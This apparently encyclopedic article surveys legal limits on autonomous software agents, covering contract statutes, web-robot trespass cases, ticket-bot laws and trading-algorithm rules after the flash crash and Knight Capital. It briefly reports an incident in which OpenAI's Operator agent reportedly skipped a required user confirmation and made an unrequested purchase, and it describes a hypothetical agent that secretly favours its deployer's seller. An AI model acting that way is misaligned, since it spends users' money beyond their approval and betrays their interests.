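# Legal restrictions on autonomous software agents that act for users

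## What a software agent is and how law can restrict one

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation without approval of each step. People and companies use agents to buy goods, book travel, trade securities, write code and sign in to accounts. Legal limits on such programs go back to the web robots of the 1990s. Most come from general law on contracts, injuries, property and computer intrusion, which courts apply to agents as cases arise. In a June 2026 survey, the law firm Baker McKenzie found few American statutes or judgments that mentioned AI agents by name.

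### Agents, ordinary programs and chatbots

Computer scientists argued over the word "agent" long before language models. In 1997, *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser collected the definitions then in use and tested them on a payroll program. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence or autonomy" in work done for a user, and Franklin and Graesser asked whether that would include payroll software, or payroll software that started itself on a certain day of the month. They concluded that a payroll program is not an agent, because an agent acts on its surroundings over time and so changes what it will sense later, whereas a payroll program's output has no effect on its next input. A thermostat does meet their definition, as the simplest sort of agent. A definition that broad does no harm in a taxonomy, but it is far too broad for a statute, since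 legislators have reason to worry about programs that act for one person in dealings with another.

Chatbots that only answer questions also fall outside the definition, because they leave it to a human to act. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of planning a trip. A language model can write an itinerary, but a human has to read it and act on it, which limits the damage a bad answer can do. When the program books the flights itself, nobody checks for mistakes before it pays. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes the same distinction in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), and also distinguishes agents from traditional automation, which follows predefined rules. ChatGPT users can pick an agent mode from a drop-down menu, according to AARP, the American association for older people, so the same service may be a chatbot in one conversation and an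 agent in the next.

Official bodies have not agreed on a definition of a software agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* uses "AI agent" for a single unit and reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and finds a persistent gap between the definitions and the technology. In American law, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which gives electronic signatures legal force, defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means of starting an action, or responding to a record, without a person's review at the time. Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. It probably covers payroll programs too. That breadth is harmless in a statute meant to keep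 contracts valid, but a ban with the same definition would outlaw a lot of office software.

### The people a rule can address

A legal person is a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Software is not a legal person. Riedl and Desai point out that a program, unlike a human agent, cannot face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaving. A legal restriction on a software agent therefore has to apply to a person or organisation connected with it.

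The developer builds the model or the agent (the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider"). The deployer runs the agent, for itself or for customers. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, which in consumer products means the user. The other parties are the owner of the website or platform that the agent visits and, sometimes, an injured third party who never agreed to deal with a machine. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a retailer that writes and runs its own purchasing agent is developer, deployer and principal.

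Identifying the principal can be harder than the definition suggests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent and thereby becomes that agent's user. The legal scholar Lior, whose work *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews, would look at who was involved, who supervised and who could directly control the agent's actions, and accepts that the developer and deployer may both be principals. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the developer's role as a third party. Unlike an estate agent, who answers only to a landlord, a holiday-booking agent answers to a traveller after its developer has already fixed what it can do and which requests it will refuse.

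Regulators have mostly refused to accept this complexity as an excuse. The CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, makes a business as responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In California, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though Baker McKenzie notes that defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability.

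*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that human accountability will not be enough as agents run for longer with less supervision, and that law will have to sanction the agents directly by imposing consequences that impede their goals. According to the paper, a penalty deters only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved, which requires a way to tell one agent from another. This forecast concerns programs far more independent than a shopping assistant, and the British and Californian rules do not depend on it.

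### Forms of restriction

Lawmakers and property owners have six main ways to limit an agent.

1. Prohibition makes an activity unlawful. Example: a statute that forbids programs to buy concert tickets in bulk.
2. Prior approval forbids an activity until an authority has licensed, certified or permitted it. Example: a permit that a company needs before it tests a driverless car on public roads.
3. Design and conduct duties allow the activity on conditions. Example: a duty to fit a kill switch, a control that stops a system, or cancels its pending actions, at once.
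4. Registration is a duty to record a system and link it to an identifiable responsible person. Example: a number on a drone that leads to its owner.
5. A liability rule allows the activity but makes someone pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability the victim need not prove carelessness. Example: a firm that must pay whenever its delivery robot knocks somebody down.
6. A private owner may have a right to exclude, which courts will enforce. Example: eBay's user agreement, which since 20 February 2026 has expressly barred "buy-for-me agents" without the company's permission, a change that Liz Morton reported in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*.

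Several kinds of legal restriction can apply either to building an agent or to deploying one. Requiring a licence to train a powerful model restricts building. It binds the developer before anyone knows how customers will use the model, and it burdens harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A ban on unattended bank transfers restricts deployment, so people can still use the same model to sort email.

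Each approach has a weakness. Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a legislature could make that training compulsory, but Riedl and Desai observe that a malicious user with the hardware and skill can run a base model that never had it. Only a rule on use can reach that person, and only if someone catches them. Rules on deployment are weak because the deployer may not understand what it has deployed. According to *How to Count AIs*, an agent's objectives emerge from a mixture of training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes.

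### Ownership, harm and social effects

Ownership questions arise when an agent visits a website, because it uses the site owner's computers. In the United States, disputes over this have centred on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes access to computers without authorisation. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held in Amazon v. Perplexity that the user of an AI browser, rather than its developer, "accesses" the site. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), from Ropes & Gray, describes the ruling as narrow. Ownership questions also arise over what the agent produces. American copyright generally requires a human author, so Baker McKenzie warn that code an agent writes from a high-level prompt may have no protection. An agent could own money or goods itself only if a legislature made it a legal person.

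Harm covers loss and injury. Riedl and Desai, writing about shopping agents, distinguish four problems. An agent is an errant tool when it exceeds the user's wishes, and a bad tool when it helps a malicious user do damage faster. The third problem is disloyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys at $450 because its deployer has a deal with that seller. The user got what they asked for and may never learn of the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The fourth problem is a lack of disclosure, because a seller who cannot tell whom the agent represents cannot judge whether to do business with that person.

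The social concern covers jobs, fairness, privacy and lost skills. Businesses first used agents in customer service, sales and software operations, which employees also do. The CMA lists biased decisions that consumers cannot see or challenge, heavy use of personal data, and consumers gradually losing the ability to notice an agent's mistakes. In March 2026 these harms were mostly predictions, since *Agentic AI and consumers* also found that agents still had limited authority to act for consumers. Liability rules are poorly suited to such harms. A shopper can sue over a wrong order, but it is hard to see who would sue, or for how much, if people in general forgot how to compare insurance policies.

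### A shopping agent buys the wrong goods

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. In a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, Fowler explained that Operator needed his logins for grocery services, which also gave it access to saved credit cards. A few minutes later, Fowler received a card alert for a $31.43 purchase. The AI Incident Database records that Operator reportedly bypassed OpenAI's requirement for user confirmation, and that OpenAI acknowledged the failure.

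An agent's error can also be less clear. Suppose an American shopper gives an agent a payment card and tells it to buy an electric kettle for under $60. The agent signs in to the shopper's account on a marketplace whose terms ban agents and buys a kettle for $48. The order meets every instruction, but the kettle is useless to the shopper because it runs only on European voltage.

Existing payment law deals with part of this. If the card is a debit card, the law presumes that a consumer who handed over credentials authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). A shopper who used a credit card has more protection, because federal rules allow disputes over goods that the buyer has not accepted or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant absorbs the loss. If the shopper says the charge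 was unauthorised, the card issuer generally refunds it first and can then pass the loss to the merchant unless the merchant proves authorisation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a merchant can prove authorisation when a program placed the order. No statute settles who bears the loss between the shopper and the company behind the shopping agent. Goodwin expects case-by-case disputes over what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

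A law that prohibited agents from paying would change the outcome of this example most. The agent could still compare kettles, but the shopper would have to make the purchase and might notice the problem with the plug. The law would also prevent every other shopper from having an agent make purchases, including those whose agents never make a mistake.

Under prior approval, the deployer would need a licence before its first sale. An examiner might well test whether the agent can exceed a spending limit, but is unlikely to test it on voltages. The cost of the licence would burden small shopping services more than large ones.

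A design duty could require the agent to get confirmation before each purchase, which AARP reports OpenAI now promises voluntarily. It could also require a record of what the user approved. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme in which the agent's provider converts a request into enforceable limits, such as a 15-minute search with no purchase, and shows them to the user for approval before the agent starts. The provider also digitally signs an authorisation that the retailer can check. In the kettle case, that record would help the deployer more than the shopper, because the deployer could use it to prove that nobody mentioned voltage. Goodwin recommends a pause for unusual merchants and atypical amounts, but a $48 kettle from a familiar marketplace would not trigger one.

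Registration would give the marketplace and the seller an identifiable party to complain to, though it would not stop the order. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed registration and identification for autonomous agents, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites with approval, and the card networks are already building private versions. Visa requires providers of agentic payments to register. American Express says in *The next generation of commerce* that it will in future protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided the agent sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. The shopper would then not bear the loss, if buying a kettle that matched the instructions counts as an error.

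If liability depended on carelessness, the shopper would have to show that the deployer should have made its agent check the voltage. Strict liability, which Lior favours for harm caused by AI agents, would remove that burden. The deployer would pay, then try to recover the money from the developer or by charging its customers higher fees.

The marketplace's right to exclude agents does not help the shopper recover the $48. The marketplace could block the agent or close the account, and Ropes & Gray note that a breach of terms of service can also support claims for breach of contract, trespass to chattels (interference with another's belongings) or unfair competition. A contract claim requires a defendant who accepted the contract, which here is the shopper who opened the account. A ban on agents may therefore be easiest to enforce against the person the agent was supposed to serve.

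## The first agents and bots, 1994 to 2019: contracts, trespass and ticket sales

Before anyone tried to ban software agents, lawyers worried that the deals agents made would not count.

### Can a computer make a contract?

In *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, Allen and Widdison (1996) ask whether a sale handled by a computer creates a contract and, if so, between whom. In their example, a buyer who has never dealt with a widget merchant contacts the merchant's computer and asks for a price. The computer checks the stock, calculates a price with a formula it has developed itself, accepts the order, dispatches the widgets and debits the buyer's bank account. The merchant never learns of the sale.

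For a contract, English and American law both require two parties, an agreement between them, an intention to be legally bound, and something of value from each side. The agreement is the difficult part here, because courts normally find one by identifying an offer and an acceptance. The buyer's order is probably the offer and the computer's reply looks like the acceptance, but an acceptance has to express somebody's intention to agree. The computer cannot be a party to a contract, and the merchant did not know about the order. A lawyer could argue that the program expressed the merchant's intention, but the program had rewritten its own pricing formula since the merchant last changed it, which weakens that argument.

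One possible solution was to make the computer a legal person, as the law already did with companies and, for some purposes, ships. Allen and Widdison saw no objection in principle, but they did see practical problems. It was unclear whether the "person" would be the hardware or the software, which might sit on several sites under different owners. A public register could settle that, but it would cost money, and traders willing to register their computers could more cheaply sign an agreement with each other about computer-made orders. Registration would also give a computer's owners only enforceable contracts, without the limited liability that a company's owners get.

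Courts could instead treat the computer as a mere tool, like a fax machine, so that whatever it sent came from its owner. An American appeals court had done roughly this in State Farm v. Bockhorst. A motorist whose insurance had lapsed killed a pedestrian, then posted a cheque and asked the insurer to reinstate the policy retroactively. The insurer's local agent warned the company about the accident, but its clerks found that the computer had no way to record it. They entered the rest of the request, the computer issued a notice of reinstatement, and the court held the company to it. Allen and Widdison accepted the result but thought the general rule too harsh, because it would hold owners to any message their machines could possibly produce, even when the recipient knew something had gone wrong. If a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, the customer can hardly claim that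 the seller has changed the price. (Balke and Eymann (2008), in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents*, list the pair as supporters of the tool approach, which is a misreading.)

A court could also keep the old doctrine unchanged. A program that accepts any offer above a fixed price expresses its owner's intention, so its contracts would stand, but contracts made by a program that learns would fail. Whether a sale was binding would depend on how the software worked, which the buyer might know nothing about and the seller might not care about.

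Allen and Widdison expected courts to relax the requirement of intention. A merchant who makes a computer available for trading has a general intention to honour its deals, and judges could decide that this is enough. The closest precedent was the rule that people who sign a contract without reading it are still bound by it, though Allen and Widdison admitted that the comparison was loose, since someone who signs an unread contract at least knows that there is a contract. In the longer term, they predicted growing pressure to treat computers as legal persons, a debate that revived after 2017.

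### The statutes of 1999 and 2000

Legislatures settled whether software agents can form contracts before many courts had to. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute, in 1999. Since then 49 states have enacted it, and New York has its own law. The federal E-SIGN Act adopted an almost identical definition of an electronic agent in 2000. Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or saw the terms, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", which is close to the reasoning Allen and Widdison had predicted.

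Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. If a company's computer orders goods when stock runs low, the company has ordered them. E-SIGN similarly bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

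The drafters considered artificial intelligence. Their comment describes an electronic agent as a tool that works within its preset programming, but adds that agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" might appear within the useful life of the Act. Such agents, in a description borrowed from Allen and Widdison, could learn through experience and modify their own instructions. If they appear, courts may interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise these new abilities. The comment gives judges in 2026 no guidance on whether the person who uses such an agent should be responsible for less or for more.

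UETA also has a rule on mistakes, which is the closest the Act comes to restricting how people build agents. A human who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. Suppose a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 and the website takes the order at once. The buyer can cancel by notifying the seller promptly, returning the goods and keeping no benefit from them. A seller can prevent this by adding a confirmation screen, and one who doesn't risks only losing the sale. The parties cannot waive the rule by agreement.

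The rule protects people from their own slips but not from their agents' mistakes, such as buying a shopper a kettle for the wrong voltage. In *Spirits in a Material World*, Kerr (1999) considered this a serious gap. Kerr imagined a factory's purchasing program that has to weigh dwindling supplies, limited warehouse space and preferred suppliers. Sooner or later it will make an offer that is logical but that no manager would have approved, and a supplier who realises this may quickly accept it. According to the official comment, the ordinary law of mistake covers errors by machines. Kerr answered that this law helps people who were mistaken, whereas attribution treats the program's offer as the factory's own deliberate act. Section 9 does leave courts some room, because it determines only whose act a message was, while the message's effect depends on the circumstances and other law.

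Kerr rejected legal personhood for the same practical reasons as Allen and Widdison, and proposed borrowing from the law on human agents. Users would have to honour a program's deal if they had consented to that kind of operation (actual authority) or had let outsiders believe that they had (apparent authority). If the program went beyond both, they could refuse the deal or adopt it afterwards. Roman slaves were a precedent, because they ran much of the city's commerce and made contracts without being legal persons. They were also a warning, because a master who had not authorised a slave's contract could enforce it against the other side and escape it himself.

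Kerr especially liked the rule in agency law that a principal cannot later adopt an unauthorised deal if the other side did not know the principal existed. Applied to software, this rule would give traders a reason to reveal that the other side was dealing with a machine.

Balke and Eymann objected that agency law applies only to legal persons and expects an agent to accept the role, which software cannot do. They also pointed out that Kerr had taken only the part of agency law that concerns outsiders, so a user whose program overspends would have no claim against the program. But the user has no such claim under UETA either, and under Kerr's proposal would at least sometimes not have to pay. The stronger reason for caution is that sellers cannot see what limits a buyer has put on a program and would bear the loss whenever a court found that the program had exceeded them.

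### eBay and the price-comparison robots

The contract statutes assume two willing parties. Robots raised a different problem when they visited websites whose owners did not want them.

In 1994 the programmer Martijn Koster proposed a convention for web robots, programs that visit sites automatically and copy what they find. The site owner posts a file called robots.txt listing the areas that robots should avoid, and robots are expected to read it first. Compliance is voluntary. The major search engines complied, but by the end of the decade some operators of commercial robots did not, and site owners who wanted to stop them had to go to court.

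Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, ran a website on which shoppers could search more than a hundred online auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. In early 1998 eBay let Bidder's Edge list auctions of Beanie Babies and Furbies, and in April 1999 it let the company copy listings more widely for 90 days while the two negotiated a licence. They failed to agree, mainly because eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a shopper asked for something, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually into its own database, which made searches faster and let it alert users to new bids. Bidder's Edge stopped copying when eBay asked, then resumed in November 1999 after learning that rival sites were listing eBay auctions. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by routing its requests through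 other people's servers.

eBay sued, and the United States District Court, N.D. California, in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (2000), granted a preliminary injunction. The two sides agreed that the robots made about 100,000 requests a day but disputed how large a burden this was. eBay put it at up to 1.53% of the requests it received and 1.10% of the data it transferred during certain periods in late 1999. Bidder's Edge said no more than 1.11% and 0.70%. eBay estimated its damages at between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months, but the judge, Ronald Whyte, found the calculation flawed, because it gave Bidder's Edge a proportional share of eBay's total costs instead of measuring what the robots had added. eBay could not point to any breakdown or lost customer.

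eBay claimed trespass to chattels, arguing that the robots interfered with its servers. Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a site that is open to the public. Judge Whyte disagreed because the servers were private property and eBay admitted the public on conditions that did not allow robots of this kind. The claim also requires damage, and Whyte found that the robots caused it by using server capacity, however little, that eBay then could not use for anything else.

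An injunction also required a possibility of harm that money could not repair. eBay compared the requests to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check a competitor's prices. Whyte thought the comparison inappropriate. To match the facts, the robots would have to be invisible, get in nobody's way and make up less than 2% of customers, and such robots might well threaten no irreparable harm. The prospect of imitators persuaded him instead. If Bidder's Edge could carry on, other companies would send robots too, until eBay's system slowed, failed or lost data.

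This argument decided the case, but it is open to criticism. It holds one company responsible for what others may do later, and almost any website could use it against almost any robot. Still, it was more than speculation here, since Bidder's Edge had itself resumed copying because its competitors were doing so.

The injunction barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy any part of eBay's auction database without written permission. eBay had to post a $2 million bond in case the order later proved wrong. Bidder's Edge could still use information it collected by other means. The district court did not rule on eBay's other claims, including one under the CFAA. The companies settled in 2001, before an appeals court could review the trespass theory.

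The case is less useful against a modern shopping agent than it seems. Bidder's Edge copied millions of listings whether or not anyone had asked for them. A program that looks up one item because its user wants to buy it does much what eBay had wanted Bidder's Edge to do. Whyte did not decide whether eBay could also have barred such lookups, although his order suggests that individual queries might have fallen within eBay's consent and that Bidder's Edge's repeated queries exceeded it.

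### The requirement of harm

Critics thought Whyte had wrongly borrowed from the law of trespass to land. Merrell (2002) explained in *Trespass to Chattels in the Age of the Internet* that a landowner can sue over a harmless intrusion, but the owner of a movable object must show actual harm. A Massachusetts court once rejected a claim against someone who had patted a dog, because the dog was unhurt. Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek, the case that first extended the doctrine to electronic signals, did involve harm. Teenagers used a computer to guess a small telephone company's access codes, made some 1,300 calls in about seven hours and left some subscribers unable to get a line. Merrell thought nuisance law made more sense, since it would let a court weigh the burden on the website against the benefit to shoppers who want to compare prices, but preferred a statute to either.

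In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that trespass to chattels does not cover an electronic message that neither damages a computer system nor impairs its working. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six rounds of email criticising the company's employment practices to as many as 35,000 employees over nearly two years. Intel asked him to stop and tried to block the messages before it sued. The emails took up some of its employees' time and attention but did not harm its computers. The majority did not reject the eBay injunction, which it read as resting on the threat to eBay's system if others copied Bidder's Edge.

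After Hamidi, a website owner in California suing for trespass needed evidence of actual or threatened harm to the system. This is hard to show against a program that loads a few dozen pages for one customer. The requirement is sensible if the purpose of the claim is to protect machines. But website owners also wanted to protect other things, such as advertising revenue and control over who resold their goods, so they looked for other claims.

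In Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies (2007), a federal court in California granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction against RMG, which sold software that let ticket brokers search Ticketmaster's site and buy tickets automatically. The software got past the distorted-text puzzles meant to keep programs out. The court did not need to find that any server had slowed down. The site's terms of use banned automated access, and the court thought RMG had probably accepted those terms by using the site. Viewing a web page also makes a temporary copy of it in the viewer's computer, and the terms allowed such copies only on certain conditions, so a program that broke the conditions probably infringed copyright. The puzzles counted as a technological protection, which federal copyright law forbids people to bypass or to sell tools for bypassing.

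This reasoning gives a website owner much more power than trespass law did. Under Hamidi, the owner has to show that a program harmed its computers, whereas under RMG it can prohibit programs in its own terms, which even a harmless program would then break. RMG was a sympathetic case for such a rule because RMG's customers were taking tickets that other people wanted, but the copyright argument did not depend on that.

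### Early worries about trust, privacy and dependence

People who wrote about agents in these years also feared effects that no single owner or buyer could sue over. In *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, Wobbrock (1998) described programs that already searched hundreds of sites for the lowest price, sorted email by watching what the user read, or bought theatre tickets, booked dinner and ordered flowers. Wobbrock predicted that people would come to rely on agents as heavily as on electricity, and quoted warnings about lost privacy and people's "increasing loss of the sense of control". An email agent that learns this way has to monitor what its user reads, and one that travels between computers may pass on what it knows to other agents.

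Ten years later, Balke and Eymann treated trust as necessary for agents to succeed. Users would have to believe that their agents would do as intended, that their privacy was safe, and that the law covered automated deals as well as ordinary ones. Balke and Eymann thought researchers had done a good deal of work on the first two and little on the law. By then the American statutes had at least made the contracts valid, but they did not address privacy or over-reliance. UETA could not easily have done so, since its drafters meant it to remove barriers to electronic trade and leave other law alone.

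Wobbrock called for careful design and regulation, not an end to agents. The fears were mostly predictions about products that few people used. When American legislators acted against bots, they addressed sold-out concerts and fake accounts, two problems that voters had experienced themselves.

### Bans aimed at a purpose

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in December 2016. It forbids bypassing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or to keep its online sales in order. It also bars anyone who took part in the bypassing, or who knew or should have known about it, from reselling the tickets. The Act applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it.

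The Act prohibits evading a seller's controls, whether a program or a group of people does it. Despite its name, it never defines a bot, so the drafters avoided the problem that a broad definition of "agent" would cover payroll software. The text may still cover an ordinary fan's agent that buys two seats within the limit, if the agent solves a puzzle meant to keep programs from exceeding that limit. Such a purchase is far from what Congress had in mind.

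The FTC brought no case for four years. In January 2021 it announced settlements with three New York ticket brokers and their owners. The agency alleged that they had used automated software and hundreds of false accounts and credit cards to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The judgments totaled over $31 million, but the defendants could not pay that much, and the FTC settled for about $3.7 million.

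After another four years, in March 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously. In August it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. The complaint alleged that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about 14 months. It allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per buyer. Key Investment Group had already filed its own suit, arguing that it did not use bots and that the Act should not apply to it. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. They alleged, among other things, that Ticketmaster had knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits and then earned fees when the brokers resold the tickets on its platform.

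That makes five federal cases in almost nine years. The evidence suggests that brokers kept using bots despite the ban, so deterrence probably doesn't explain the low number. In November 2022, six years after the Act passed, Ticketmaster partly blamed heavy bot traffic for the failure of its advance sale for Taylor Swift's tour, and the FTC's later complaints describe buying on a larger scale than the 2021 cases did.

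The more likely reason for the small number of cases is that violations are hard to prove and the ticket seller, which is best placed to prove them, has mixed motives. A broker with thousands of accounts, borrowed addresses and many payment cards looks like thousands of fans to anyone without the seller's records, which could connect the accounts. If the FTC's allegations against Ticketmaster are right, the seller also profits when the broker succeeds. An agency that depends on such a company for its evidence will bring few cases. The penalties may not deter brokers much either, since those who settled in 2021 paid about 12% of what they owed. The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence about whether it is wise to ban bots by purpose, but it does suggest that enforcing a ban requires someone who has the records and a reason to hand them over.

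California's 2018 bot law, in force since July 2019, defines a bot as an online account where all or nearly all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. It bans using a bot to communicate with a person in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable under the law. Kerr had hoped in 1999 that the risk of losing a contract would persuade traders to disclose their machines, and the California law requires some of them to do so.

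The obligation is narrow, partly by design. Early drafts would have required platforms to investigate accounts reported as bots, but legislators dropped that requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that it would threaten anonymous human speakers. The final law places no duty on platforms and contains no penalty of its own, so the state must rely on its general law against unfair business practices. A shopping agent that deals only with a retailer's computer probably falls outside the law, since it deceives no person. To enforce the law, prosecutors must find out who runs an account and prove what that person intended, and public enforcement has been rare.

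## Trading algorithms from 2010: limits after market crashes

Financial regulators went much further than the legislators who dealt with ticket bots. From 2010, they wrote detailed rules on how firms must test and limit their trading programs, and required that staff be able to stop them.

### How a trading program works

A fund that wants to sell a large number of shares rarely sells them in one order, because other traders would see it and lower the prices they offer. The fund's broker gives the full order, called the parent order, to a program, which divides it into many small child orders and sends them to exchanges over minutes or hours. The program uses market data to choose the time, price and size of each child order. It counts the shares sold and stops when the parent order is complete. People choose the total and the strategy but do not approve individual child orders.

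A faulty trading program can repeat its mistake thousands of times before anyone reads the first alert, and each mistaken order may look normal by itself. The orders move prices, and other firms' programs respond to the new prices within fractions of a second, often by selling too.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. In findings published that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they traced the crash to one large sale made when traders were already nervous.

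A trader decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The trader could have hired an intermediary or entered the orders by hand, but used a program. According to WatersTechnology's summary of the findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

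That instruction makes sense only if heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, passing the same contracts back and forth. Because volume rose, the program sold faster into a falling market and finished in about 20 minutes. The same trader had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and programs whose rules also covered price and time.

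The program correctly followed its user's instructions, in conditions the user had not planned for. The futures stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. In June 2010 the SEC approved similar pauses for individual shares, at first for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

The sale was probably not the only cause of the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with manipulating the E-mini market on many days, including the day of the crash, by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year.

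### Checks before each order

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It had proposed the rule in January, before the crash, in response to what traders called "naked access". Only members can send orders to an exchange, but some brokers let customers send orders directly under the broker's membership, without any check by the broker. According to WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), the SEC had grown concerned that not all brokers were controlling the risks of such arrangements.

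The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed the customer's credit limit or the firm's own capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that are far from normal in price or size, or that look like duplicates. They must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot substitute its own. The broker must document a review of the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

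The SEC let each broker set its own limits. This makes sense because an order that is normal for a pension fund would be disastrous for a small firm, but it also means a broker can set a limit so high that it never blocks an order. The rule does not cover futures, and even if it had, it would probably not have stopped the sale of 6 May, because the trader intended to sell 75,000 contracts.

Compliance is fairly cheap. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports an SEC estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on the rule, at a cost of roughly $92,000 per firm including equipment. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the American brokers' self-regulatory body, refers to a 2016 rule requiring individuals who design or significantly modify trading algorithms at member firms to register.

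### Knight Capital loses $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the order router malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The router was the program that turned incoming "parent" orders into the "child" orders sent to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the malfunction in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

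The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterwards. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

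From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the old flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Because its count no longer worked, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

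Senior staff soon saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. Staff had to watch the firm's main risk monitor themselves, and it did not display the limits. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

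In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

The market access rule had been in force for about a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, when the rule required a statement that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error that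 the chief executive had not noticed. A correct certificate would hardly have prevented the accident, because the chief executive believed that the controls were adequate.

Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not examine what else could send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the new code could have prevented the events of 1 August.

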